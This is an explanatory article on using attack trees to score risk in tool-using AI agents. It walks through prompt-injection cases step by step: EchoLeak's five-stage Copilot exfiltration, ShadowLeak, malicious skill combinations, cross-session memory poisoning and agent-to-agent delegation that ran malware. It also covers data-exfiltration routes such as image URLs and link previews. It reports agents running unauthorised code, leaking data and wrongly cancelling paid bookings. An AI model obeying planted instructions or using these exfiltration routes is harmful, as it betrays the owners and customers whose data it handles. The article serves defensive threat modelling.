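# Attack trees for AI agents that use tools, and how test results for each entry point combine into system risk

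## What is an attack tree, and what is different about an agent?

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is the root, at the top, and the branches below break it down into alternatives and joint requirements until each leaf is a concrete step. Security engineers have drawn attack trees for safes, email encryption, power grids and aircraft electronics. A newer subject is the language model agent, a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) carries out tasks for a user by reading outside material and operating other software. Some developers of these models now publish measured success rates for attacks on them, usually with a separate figure for each kind of environment tested. An attack tree offers a way to combine these figures to estimate the risk to a whole system.

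### The safe

The method owes much of its spread to the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *Attack Trees* (1999), an article for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Schneier drew a tree for a burglar who wants to open a safe. Part of it looks like this:

- Open the safe (the root; any one branch is enough)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
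  - Learn the combination (any one branch is enough)
    - Find it written down
    - Bribe the owner
    - Eavesdrop on the owner (both branches are necessary)
      - Listen in on a conversation
      - Get the owner to say the combination during it

Most of the branching points here are OR nodes, which the attacker achieves by completing any one of the children. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the owner must mention the combination and the burglar must be close enough to hear it.

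After drawing the tree, the analyst assigns a value to each leaf and works upwards. Schneier began with "possible" and "impossible". Only two attacks on the safe remained possible, cutting it open and bribing the owner, so a defender would know where to spend money. Dollar values add detail. Defending against one attack raises the burglar's cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe. He then supposed that the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise and now costs $80,000 to corrupt. The cost of opening the safe rose only to $60,000, because the burglar would switch to another branch, presumably hiring thugs to make threats.

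Schneier drew a similar lesson from a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. Users worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys. The tree showed that the choice hardly mattered, because an attacker could far more easily record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's hard drive than break either key.

The values also depend on who is attacking. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison. Bored graduate students will probably not resort to blackmail, so a defender who fears only them can ignore whole branches of the tree. A tree may also be incomplete. Schneier advised giving a draft to someone else to add what the first author missed, possibly over several months, and accepted that everyone might still miss an attack.

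Later papers extended the notation. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formalised the sequential AND node, which requires the attacker to achieve all the children in a fixed order. For example, an intruder may have to gain an ordinary user's privileges on a file server before exploiting a local flaw to take full control. An attack-defence tree, as defined in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025), shows the defender's countermeasures in the same diagram as the attacker's steps.

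### Chance failures and chosen attacks

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs introduced in 1961 to study ballistic missiles. A fault tree has a system failure at its root and failures of single components at its leaves. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that the basic versions of the two are mathematically the same object. Its example is a wooden gate whose fault tree and attack tree have the same structure. The gate fails if the planks rot or the hinges rust, and the hinges rust only if they are made of iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. A burglar gets through by cracking the planks or dislodging the hinges, and can dislodge the hinges only if the alloy is fragile and the burglar has a crowbar and enough strength.

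When the leaves carry probabilities, safety engineers and security analysts combine them differently, because components fail by chance but attackers choose what to try. Suppose that an OR node has two children with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A safety engineer calculates the probability that at least one of the two failures happens, which is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65 if the failures are independent. A security analyst traditionally takes the larger number, 0.5, on the assumption that the attacker will try only the better option. Budde and colleagues gave a small tree for which the first method yields 0.455 and the second 0.35, and remarked that many reviews of the field overlook the discrepancy. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) recorded the same split.

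Taking the larger number suits an attacker who gets a single try. For a burglar who can try the planks and then, if that fails, the hinges, the probability of getting in is again 0.65, provided the two attempts are independent. The right convention therefore depends on the attacker, and much of the disagreement over how to score an agent arises because analysts assume different kinds of attacker.

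Budde and colleagues gave another reason for the security tradition. They judged that the chance of a given attack working is very hard to know, partly because of vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. By contrast, a manufacturer can estimate how long a pump will run before it breaks. Agents have partly changed this, because a developer can run the same attack against a model hundreds of times and count the successes, which no one could do with bribing a safe's owner. However, the count covers only the attacks in the test, and a real attacker may use better ones.

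### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a system for running code. The model reads this text and writes either an answer or a call to one of the tools. If it writes a call, the program carries it out and adds the result, such as a web page or a list of messages, to the text, which the model then reads again. One task can take many rounds, and each round can bring in material that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

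*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides what the model receives into a trusted prompt, which contains the instructions, and untrusted data, which come from outside sources such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. Both reach the model as text in a single input. For example, if an employer asks a model to assess job applications, an applicant can put an instruction in a CV telling the model to recommend the applicant, and the model may follow it.

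This is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi described it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most discussion assumed that the person attacking a chatbot was the person typing to it. They showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could reach the model through material it was likely to retrieve, and they demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned in *Generative AI Models* (2024) that websites, emails and documents can contain instructions that a model processes but a human reader never sees.

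SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its proper instructions, or label outside content as data, but in David C's view these measures add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make.

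Schneier makes the same diagnosis in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) by comparing language models to the American phone network of the 1960s. People made free calls from pay phones by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the receiver, which worked because the network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it removed the weakness only by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that anyone can yet do this for a language model, since the ability to change its behaviour in response to what it reads is what makes it useful.

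Tools make this weakness serious. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction produces a misleading answer, but an email assistant that does so can forward private messages to a stranger and delete the evidence. Security engineers call a high-privilege program a "confused deputy" when a low-privilege outsider tricks it into acting for them, and David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies. On this view, an agent's owner should assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

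An agent can still resist most injections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, resisted every attack in a test of 129 browser scenarios. That result is compatible with David C's argument, because a developer can train a model to ignore nearly all planted instructions without making it impossible for the model to obey one. The owner is then relying on a tendency, which is the main difference between an agent and Schneier's safe. The same planted text may fail several times and then succeed, so the frequency of success is a better value for a leaf than "possible" or "impossible".

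### One number per entry point

An attack vector is one concrete way in or out of a particular system. For example, hidden instructions in a support email are a way in, and an agent's ability to send messages to outside addresses is a way out. In mathematical work on attack-defence trees, the same phrase means a string of ones and zeros that records which steps the attacker has taken. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, and the pass rate is one minus that share. If 5 out of 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 2.5% and the pass rate is 97.5%.

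Developers report these rates by surface, the kind of environment in which they tested the agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, covers robustness to prompt injection in coding, computer use (where the agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard) and browser use. The rates can differ greatly for a single model. VentureBeat compared two surfaces for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. In a graphical environment without those safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker who could make 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With the safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of cases.

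Some of those figures give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and others give the chance that at least one of many does. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 has a similar mixture. It lists the zero for browsers alongside a rate of 2.0% on a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The 2.0% is the rate when the attacker gets 15 attempts.

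The owner of an agent has to decide whether to run it and which tools to give it. An agent that writes code and also operates a desktop has both of Opus 4.6's surfaces, so neither the 0% rate nor the 17.8% rate describes the whole system. To judge the whole system from the separate rates, the owner needs to know how the vectors relate to the attacker's goal, which an attack tree records.

The same test results can imply very different system risks, depending on whether the agent's design lets a single injection reach the attacker's goal. Suppose that tests of a customer support agent find a success rate of 10% for instructions in an email and 2% for instructions on a web page. If either injection alone lets the attacker obtain a customer's records, the two leaves belong under an OR node, and an attacker who can use both routes will succeed at least 10% of the time. Now suppose that the attacker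 needs both, because the email can only make the agent open the records and the web page can only make it send them out. The leaves then belong under an AND node, and the attacker will succeed at most 2% of the time. The average of the two rates, 6%, is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

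## Where can an attacker get into a tool-using agent?

Before drawing an attack tree for an agent, its owner has to list the places where an attacker's text or code can reach it. Most of these entry points fall into four groups, based on what the attacker controls: content the agent reads while working, the tools and add-ons it uses, the memory and files it keeps between tasks, and the other agents it works with. The groups also differ in how much access the attacker needs beforehand. For example, anyone can email a company, but a malicious add-on does nothing until someone installs it.

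An attacker usually needs more than a way in. To steal data, for example, they also need a way to send it out, such as a message or web request that delivers it somewhere they can read it.

### Content the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection requires the least access. The attacker places instructions in an email, web page or shared document that the agent is likely to retrieve, and does not need to log in to anything.

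EchoLeak is a well-documented flaw in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), one of the researchers, explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker only had to send an employee an email. Copilot read mail from outsiders, even though they could not use Copilot themselves.

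The attack succeeded only if all of these steps worked, in this order:

1. The email arrived and got past a Microsoft classifier that looks for planted instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from the other material in front of it, such as internal files or the earlier conversation.
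4. The model put that information into a web address in its answer, and Microsoft's filter for outside links failed to remove the address.
5. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, as it would an image, and a Microsoft service relayed the request to the attacker's server.

In an attack tree, this is a sequential AND node with five children. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Ravia's team made this more likely by writing an email that seemed relevant to many topics, but Ravia gives no figure for how often the whole chain worked.

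The official severity scores do not fill that gap, because they measure how serious the flaw is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. A public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a US government assessment from June 2025 that lists no known exploitation. EchoLeak therefore supports marking a leaf "possible", as in Schneier's first version of the safe, but does not supply a percentage.

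### Tools, their descriptions and installable skills

Before a model can use a tool, it must read a description of what the tool does and how to call it. Whoever writes that description can therefore put text in front of the model without planting anything in an email or web page. A malicious tool can also return misleading results. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, found that agents often trust tool output too much.

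This family differs from the first in who controls the tool. When a legitimate browser tool fetches a web page with hidden instructions, the attacker controls only the content, but if the attacker wrote the tool, every description and result it provides is suspect.

Many agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. An attacker can publish a malicious skill in a public collection, and an agent's owner may install it. The agent then loads the skill whenever it seems relevant and follows its instructions with the agent's existing permissions. An obvious defence is to scan each skill for malicious content before installing it.

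*CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that gets around this defence. The "Conflict of Skills Attack" uses skills that each pass a security check but cause harm in combination. For example, one skill may collect the materials needed to reproduce a software fault, while another runs a project's automatic checks. Together they can lead the agent to run code from a submitted package without authorisation. The first skill passes on the package without warning that it was only for inspection.

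The researchers wrote 288 ordinary business tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business. Each task had rules that the agent could break by leaking data, changing records without authorisation or running unauthorised code. For each field, they collected between 49 and 73 public skills that had passed the scan, then added two or three more, an increase of at most 5%. They ran every task with and without the added skills, using five models in each of three agent programs, which gave 4,320 runs per condition. They counted a run as a violation only if something concrete happened, such as forbidden data reaching a recipient.

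The agents broke the rules in 35.02% of runs with the original skills and 58.45% with the attacker's additions. The attack accounts for the difference, 23.43 percentage points. An owner who entered 58% on a leaf of the attack tree as the effect of the attack would be including many failures that happen without it.

Having more skills does not by itself explain the increase. In OpenClaw, one of the three agent programs, the violation rate was 31.94% with the original skills and 54.24% after the attack. The rate was 26.39% when Zheng and colleagues instead added the same number of randomly chosen public skills, and 43.40% when they picked at random from the skills designed for the attack. Each comparison used only one random selection, so the exact gaps are uncertain. A scanner that looks for risky combinations of skills was no better at revealing the attack, raising the same number of severe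 alerts before and after the additions.

The experiment begins with the malicious skills already installed. In an attack tree, persuading the owner to install them is a separate leaf, joined to the rest of the attack by an AND node. If one owner in twenty would install them, the attack would raise the violation rate across all owners by an average of about 1.2 percentage points, instead of 23.

### Memory and stored files

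A model does not retain a conversation after the session ends, so many agent programs save notes, summaries and files for later use. This lets an attacker get malicious text into the agent in one session and cause harm in a later one. The agent reads the text and saves it, or saves a summary that includes it. It later reads what it saved as part of its own records, often with no sign of where it came from, and acts on it. If the agent takes notes on emails or web pages, the attacker may need no more access than for ordinary indirect prompt injection.

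*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured a version that requires more access. The attacker controls two skills before the owner installs them, but cannot watch the agent at work or edit its files between sessions. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer support records. The first malicious skill leads the agent to save the summary along with a request to upload an extra copy. Nothing has leaked yet. In a new session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's support portal. The second skill tells the agent to carry out any saved requests, so it sends one copy to the portal and another to the attacker.

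The researchers built 270 test cases from 30 pairs of tasks like these. They ran all the cases on seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 1,890 runs, and reported two success rates:

- The harm rate is the share of runs in which the attacker's intended harm happened by any route. It was 64.7%.
- The completed-chain rate is the share in which the harm happened by the planned route, with the first session's files carrying the attack into the second. It was 50.2%.

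The gap is 275 runs in which the harm occurred but the planned chain was not completed, for example because the agent had already done the damage in the first session. The harm rate suits a tree with a single leaf for "two malicious skills cause a leak". If the tree has separate branches for harm within a session and harm across sessions, the completed-chain rate belongs on the second branch, because using the harm rate there would count some incidents twice.

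Users may have trouble noticing these attacks. In 53.0% of runs, the agent both completed the user's tasks and did what the attacker wanted, so checking that the work is finished would not reveal the problem. The full chain worked most often when the stored files carried false information (61.0% of runs), compared with 49.5% when they carried instructions and 40.0% when they carried data that the agent had no authority to use. In one case, an agent's saved notes listed a product fault as resolved when customers only had a workaround, and a later session repeated the error in a public FAQ. Liao and colleagues suggest that false information works better because it contains no suspicious request for the model to refuse.

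Attacks that take longer to have an effect may also do more damage. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts published attacks by this delay and concludes that the slowest have the highest impact. This conclusion is a judgement about those published attacks, not a count of real incidents.

### Delegation between agents

Some systems divide work among several agents. For instance, one agent talks to the user and searches documents, while another runs commands on a computer. An attacker who can influence the first agent may reach the second through it.

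*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement. The attacker could only add hidden text to a document in the first agent's collection. When a user asked a question, the first agent retrieved the document and read the hidden text, which told it to run a program. It had no tool for running programs, so it passed the request to the second agent, which ran the program and reported back. The program was malware that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The user still received a correct answer.

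The researchers tested 18 models in this system and in two simpler ones, each with a single agent that could run commands itself. They classed 17 models (94.4%) as vulnerable when the malicious instructions came directly from the user, and 15 (83.3%) when they came from a document. All 18 were vulnerable when the request came from another agent. Three models that had resisted the poisoned document, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran the same malware in the two-agent system.

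These percentages are shares of models that were vulnerable, so they cannot serve as attack success rates on the leaves of a tree. Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in up to 18 trials (six versions of the attack, with up to three runs each). A model on which the attack worked once therefore counts the same as one on which it worked every time. The model versions date from November 2024 to July 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

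Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. But the models may also have been responding to their assigned role and to missing context. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's commands, and it received the command without the surrounding text that might have aroused suspicion. The danger to the system's owner is similar either way, because a model's test results as a single agent may be a poor guide to what it will do when another agent gives it orders.

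### Ways out

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. In an attack tree for data theft, these are three requirements under an AND node, so removing any one blocks the theft, even if the model would still follow a planted instruction.

It is often harder to spot how data can leave an agent than how an attacker can get in. An owner will probably think of outgoing email and file uploads, but an ordinary request for a web page can also carry data in its address. The address of an image in a chatbot's answer can do the same if the user's browser loads the image automatically.

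In EchoLeak, a single entry point gave the attacker several ways to extract data. Ravia's team first had Copilot display a link, which leaked the data only if the employee clicked on it. They then switched to an image, which needed no click, but the browser refused to load images from unapproved sites. Two Microsoft services on the approved list could relay the request. One worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and the other required no action. These alternatives belong under an OR node because if Microsoft had blocked only the clickable link, the attacker could still have used the image.

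Where stolen data leaves the system affects who can detect the theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. A malicious email led the agent to find sensitive messages and put their contents into a web request. The paper points out that the request came from the provider's servers instead of the user's browser, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and the fix came in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

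Some attacks do harm without sending data out. Only 35.6% of the test cases in the cross-session study by Liao and colleagues involved disclosing information. In the rest, the agent took an unauthorised action or corrupted a document, a record or a piece of software. The last step in these attacks uses a tool that can change something, such as a payment system or a database. Cutting off an agent's internet access would prevent many data thefts, but would not stop it from deleting a customer's records.

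Both kinds of harm still pass through a limited number of final actions, so those actions are a useful place for a check. Before an agent sends data, changes a record or runs code, a guard built by Zheng and colleagues checks where information came from and whether anyone has authorised the action. On the recruiting tasks, the guard reduced violations from 65.28% of runs to 6.67%. The agents completed about as much permitted work with the guard (65.00%) as without it (66.67%). A risky action arose in 139 of the 360 protected runs, and the guard stopped it in 115.

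Liao and colleagues' guard also reviews actions before they happen, but leaves the final decision to the agent. It tells the agent where a saved file came from, too. In tests with three agent programs, it cut the harm rate from 69.5% to 10.9%. An owner who cannot find every way in can therefore still reduce the risk considerably by controlling what the agent can do at the end.

### Why a threat catalogue is not a list of vectors

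Several organisations publish catalogues of threats to AI systems, and an owner can use these to check a tree for missing branches. Three of the best known differ mainly in how they classify threats.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It is the closest of the three to a checklist of things that go wrong with agents. It includes all four families, under headings such as "agent goal hijack" and "memory and context poisoning". It also includes problems that are not entry points, such as people trusting an agent too much and failures that spread from one agent to another.

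MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, from early research on the target to the final damage. It covers AI systems in general, including models that use no tools, such as image classifiers, and has added techniques specific to agents. It treats getting in and getting data out as separate stages, so it is the most helpful of the three for finding both ends of an attack path.

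MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 method for finding threats, divides a system into seven layers, including the underlying model, the data, the software framework and the wider network of agents. The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers. The method suits systems with many agents but leaves more of the work to the analyst.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks differently. It describes more than thirty techniques in four groups: manipulating the input, compromising the model, attacking the surrounding system or its users' privacy, and exploiting the protocols that connect agents and tools. Compromising the model includes training hidden behaviour into it, which the four families above don't cover. An owner who uses a model from an unfamiliar source would need to add a branch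 for this attack.

All these catalogues list classes of threat, because they have to apply to many systems. An attack vector belongs to one system and depends on its software, permissions and settings. EchoLeak falls under indirect prompt injection, a class that was already well known, but its vector depended on a Microsoft service that was on a list of approved sites, a detail no general catalogue could have included.

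In another case, reported in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Manifold Security found that other extensions in a user's browser could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The firm rated the problem high severity by default and critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. A user's risk therefore depended on that setting and on which other extensions they had installed. The attack needed no planted text, so an owner who had looked only for prompt injection would have missed it.

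Analysts can disagree about how to classify even a known attack. Ravia assigned EchoLeak to three classes in OWASP's older list for language model applications, and considered prompt injection the best fit of the three. Reddy and Gujral went through the attack step by step and used at least five classes from the 2023 edition of that list. Ravia argues that defenders need finer categories because they cannot tell from a broad label such as prompt injection what to detect or block.

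An owner can turn classes into vectors by asking where each class could occur in their system. For the customer support agent in the earlier example, "agent goal hijack" might become three leaves: instructions in a support email, in an attachment and on a web page the agent looks up. "Memory and context poisoning" might produce no leaves if the agent saves nothing between conversations. The owner has to repeat the exercise after connecting a new tool or changing a permission, even if the catalogue hasn't changed.

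### Where the research is thin

Once the owner has found the vectors, they need a success rate for each. Published research is much more helpful for some families of vectors than for others. The table shows how many of the 247 papers surveyed by Ling and colleagues deal with the threat closest to each family, along with the nearest heading in OWASP's list for agents. A paper can count towards more than one row.

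| Family | Nearest OWASP heading | Threat in the survey | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection | 86 |
| Tools and skills | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Malicious tools | 34 |
| Memory and stored files | Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning | 24 |
| Delegation between agents | Insecure inter-agent communication | Coordination failures | 14 |

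The counts measure researchers' attention, as Ling and colleagues stress, and do not show which threats are most dangerous. They cover papers up to April 2026, so they miss both studies of malicious skills described above. More than two thirds of the papers were preprints.

The standard tests have a similar imbalance. The two most widely used, AgentDojo (in 30 of the papers) and InjecAgent (in 11), both measure prompt injection in agents that use tools. Ling and colleagues found that the commonly reused tests rarely cover memory or communication between agents, and that few defences address either. They also found that 129 papers reported an attack success rate, but only 22 reported how useful the agent remained. Without a measure of usefulness, an agent that refuses every task would get a perfect security score.

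An owner can therefore find many measurements for planted instructions in web pages and tool results, although these may come from a different model or set of tools. For memory and delegation, the owner often has to either run new tests or borrow a figure from a study that gave the attacker different access or defined success differently.

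## How is an attack tree built for a real agent?

After listing an agent's entry points, its owner still has to work out which harms each one could lead to. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, found ordinary threat lists too vague for judging how likely or serious a threat is in a particular system. In their study of a healthcare agent, they used attack trees to specify how an attacker gets in, what conditions the attack depends on and what steps follow.

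*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer. In the example, the owner is a hypothetical solo developer who runs an online booking service. The developer gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and an email add-on lets it read and answer customers' support messages. The agent can also run shell commands (typed commands that control the computer), browse the web, edit files and keep a long-term memory. It acts without asking for confirmation, and a file in its workspace holds the login details for the live customer database.

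The method has four stages. The analyst draws the system, decides which harms matter, builds a tree for each harm and rates the risk.

### Drawing the system and choosing the harms

The drawing is a data flow diagram, which shows the programs, the data stores, the outsiders who communicate with the system and the connections among them. It also marks trust boundaries, where data pass between parts that should be trusted to different degrees. In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway relays everything between the messaging channels, the model and the tools.

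Van hamme and colleagues use the diagram to list seven assets: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent itself, the database and the service's customers. Customers are included because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

The diagram also records where each tool runs. An owner can confine some tools to a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer and the network. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page, this is optional, and the gateway stays outside the container even when one is used. The tool that sends messages runs on the gateway, so it stays outside too.

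In the second stage, the owner takes each asset and rates the damage that would result if someone read it without permission, altered it or made it unavailable. The grades are Low, Moderate and High, where High means major disruption or loss and a long or impossible recovery. Eight of the booking service's nine harmful outcomes rate High, and the ninth, a poisoned long-term memory, rates Moderate.

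The analyst also chooses who or what might cause the harm, leaving out anyone without a plausible motive and a way to reach the system. Four sources remain:

- a malicious customer with little technical skill
- a competitor with moderate skill
- an opportunistic outsider who plants instructions on web pages
- an accident, which needs no attacker

Van hamme and colleagues consider the customer the most realistic attacker, because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

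### The customer-data tree

Each tree has four levels. The root is a harmful outcome, and below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving them and the attack vectors. For a customer who wants other customers' records, the main branches are:

- Customers' personal details and booking records leave the system (the root; both objectives are necessary)
  - Manipulate the model (any one branch is enough)
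    - Direct prompt injection: instructions in a message to the agent
    - Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in an attachment to a support email
  - Get the data out (any one branch is enough)
    - Through a tool
      - Make a web request from the shell
      - Send an email
    - Through the agent's reply in Telegram
      - Include an image whose address contains the data, which Telegram loads automatically
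      - Include a link whose address contains the data, which someone has to click

The whole attack can happen while the agent handles a single email. The agent opens the attachment, follows the instructions in it, looks up other customers in the database and sends out what it finds.

The tree omits the agent's access to those records, which the attack requires. Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists such access as a separate requirement. Adding it as a third objective would show the owner another place to intervene, for example by limiting the agent to the records of the customer who wrote the email.

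### Rating the tree

The analyst makes two judgements about each vector. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector demands. It is High if the attacker has enough skill, Moderate if they fall one grade short and Low if they fall two grades short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls, and it is High where no control applies. This table combines the two into a likelihood for the vector:

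| Capability fit | Residual Low | Residual Moderate | Residual High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst then applies the max-min rule, taking the highest likelihood among the vectors for each objective and then the lowest of those values across the objectives. Finally, the analyst combines this likelihood with impact using the published risk matrix, which is equivalent to scoring Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3 and multiplying the two scores, for a result from 1 to 9.

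The customer's easiest path is hiding instructions in an attachment and sending the data out by email. Hiding the instructions presumably takes low or moderate skill, so a low-skilled customer's capability fit is High or Moderate. No control stops the injection, so the residual likelihood is High, and the table gives High for either capability fit. The same reasoning gives High for sending the data out. Both objectives are therefore High and the impact is High, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9. This matches the published score, and would still match if the analyst had misjudged the required skill by one grade.

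### What the controls change

Van hamme and colleagues first put the shell in a container with no network access. A web request from the shell now fails, and the residual likelihood of that vector drops to Low. The risk remains 9 out of 9, because the agent can still send an email through the gateway. It can also still put an image in its reply, which the developer's own Telegram app will load. (A container with no network connection could not normally reach the database either. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the database stays accessible, since the agent needs it for its work.)

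They then add two controls for the remaining exits. An allow-list limits which addresses the agent can email, and output sanitising strips or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. With these changes, they rate every exit Low, which lowers the risk to 1 × 3 = 3 even though manipulating the model is still rated High.

The score of 3 is less certain than the 9. In the combination table, a residual likelihood of Low gives an overall Low only if the capability fit is Moderate or worse, so the 3 holds only if every exit requires more skill than the customer has. If even one exit requires little skill, its overall likelihood is Moderate and the risk is 6. It seems reasonable to treat email as such an exit, since an attacker whose instructions the agent already follows only has to tell it where to send the message.

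Van hamme and colleagues note that the browser also runs outside the container, and an agent can leak data by opening a web address that contains it. Neither the mail allow-list nor sanitising replies would prevent this. OpenClaw offers an optional container for the browser, but the browser could still send data out if it can open any website, so the owner would also need to restrict which sites it visits.

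Ratings can also depend on settings outside the agent. Van hamme and colleagues rated the link lower than the image because someone has to click on it. But the security firm PromptArmor found that messaging apps with link previews fetch a link's address as soon as the message arrives, and that OpenClaw used through Telegram is exposed by default. With previews on, the link is as dangerous as the image. The overall score stays at 9, but if the owner blocked only images, data could still leak without a click.

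### Harm without an attacker

Another tree covers booking records that the agent corrupts by mistake. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so it cancels paid ones too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

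This tree also has two objectives under an AND node, although "conditions" is a better word when nobody is pursuing them. The model must produce a wrong command, and the command must change the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the first as Moderate and the second as High, because the agent has unrestricted write access. Multiplying the lower likelihood, Moderate (2), by the High impact (3) gives a risk of 6.

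Two choices affect that score. For accidents, Van hamme and colleagues cap a vector's likelihood at the chance of the original mistake. Without that cap, the combination table would have raised the likelihood to High and the risk to 9. They also rate the impact High because their method gives every cause of database corruption the rating of the worst one, which is deliberate corruption. They rate accidental corruption itself as only Moderate, which would make the risk 4.

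The remedy is a read-only role, a database account that can look up records but not change them. It lowers the second condition to Low and the risk to 3. But it also prevents the agent from cancelling the bookings that the developer wanted to cancel. As an alternative, Van hamme and colleagues suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. This keeps the agent useful, but the person has to notice the missing condition. The read-only role works only if the agent has no other way to log in, so the owner would have to remove any login details that give more access from the workspace.

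A third tree covers a competitor who plants instructions on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instructions make the agent run a query so demanding that the database stops responding and the booking service goes down. The controls are a time limit on queries, a check of each query's expected load before it runs, and a cap on the number of connections.

| Harm | Cause | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
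|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | None | High | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Container | High | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Container, mail allow-list, output sanitising | Low | 3 |
| Booking service overloaded | Competitor | None | High | 9 |
| Booking service overloaded | Competitor | Query limits | Low | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
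| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only role | Low | 3 |

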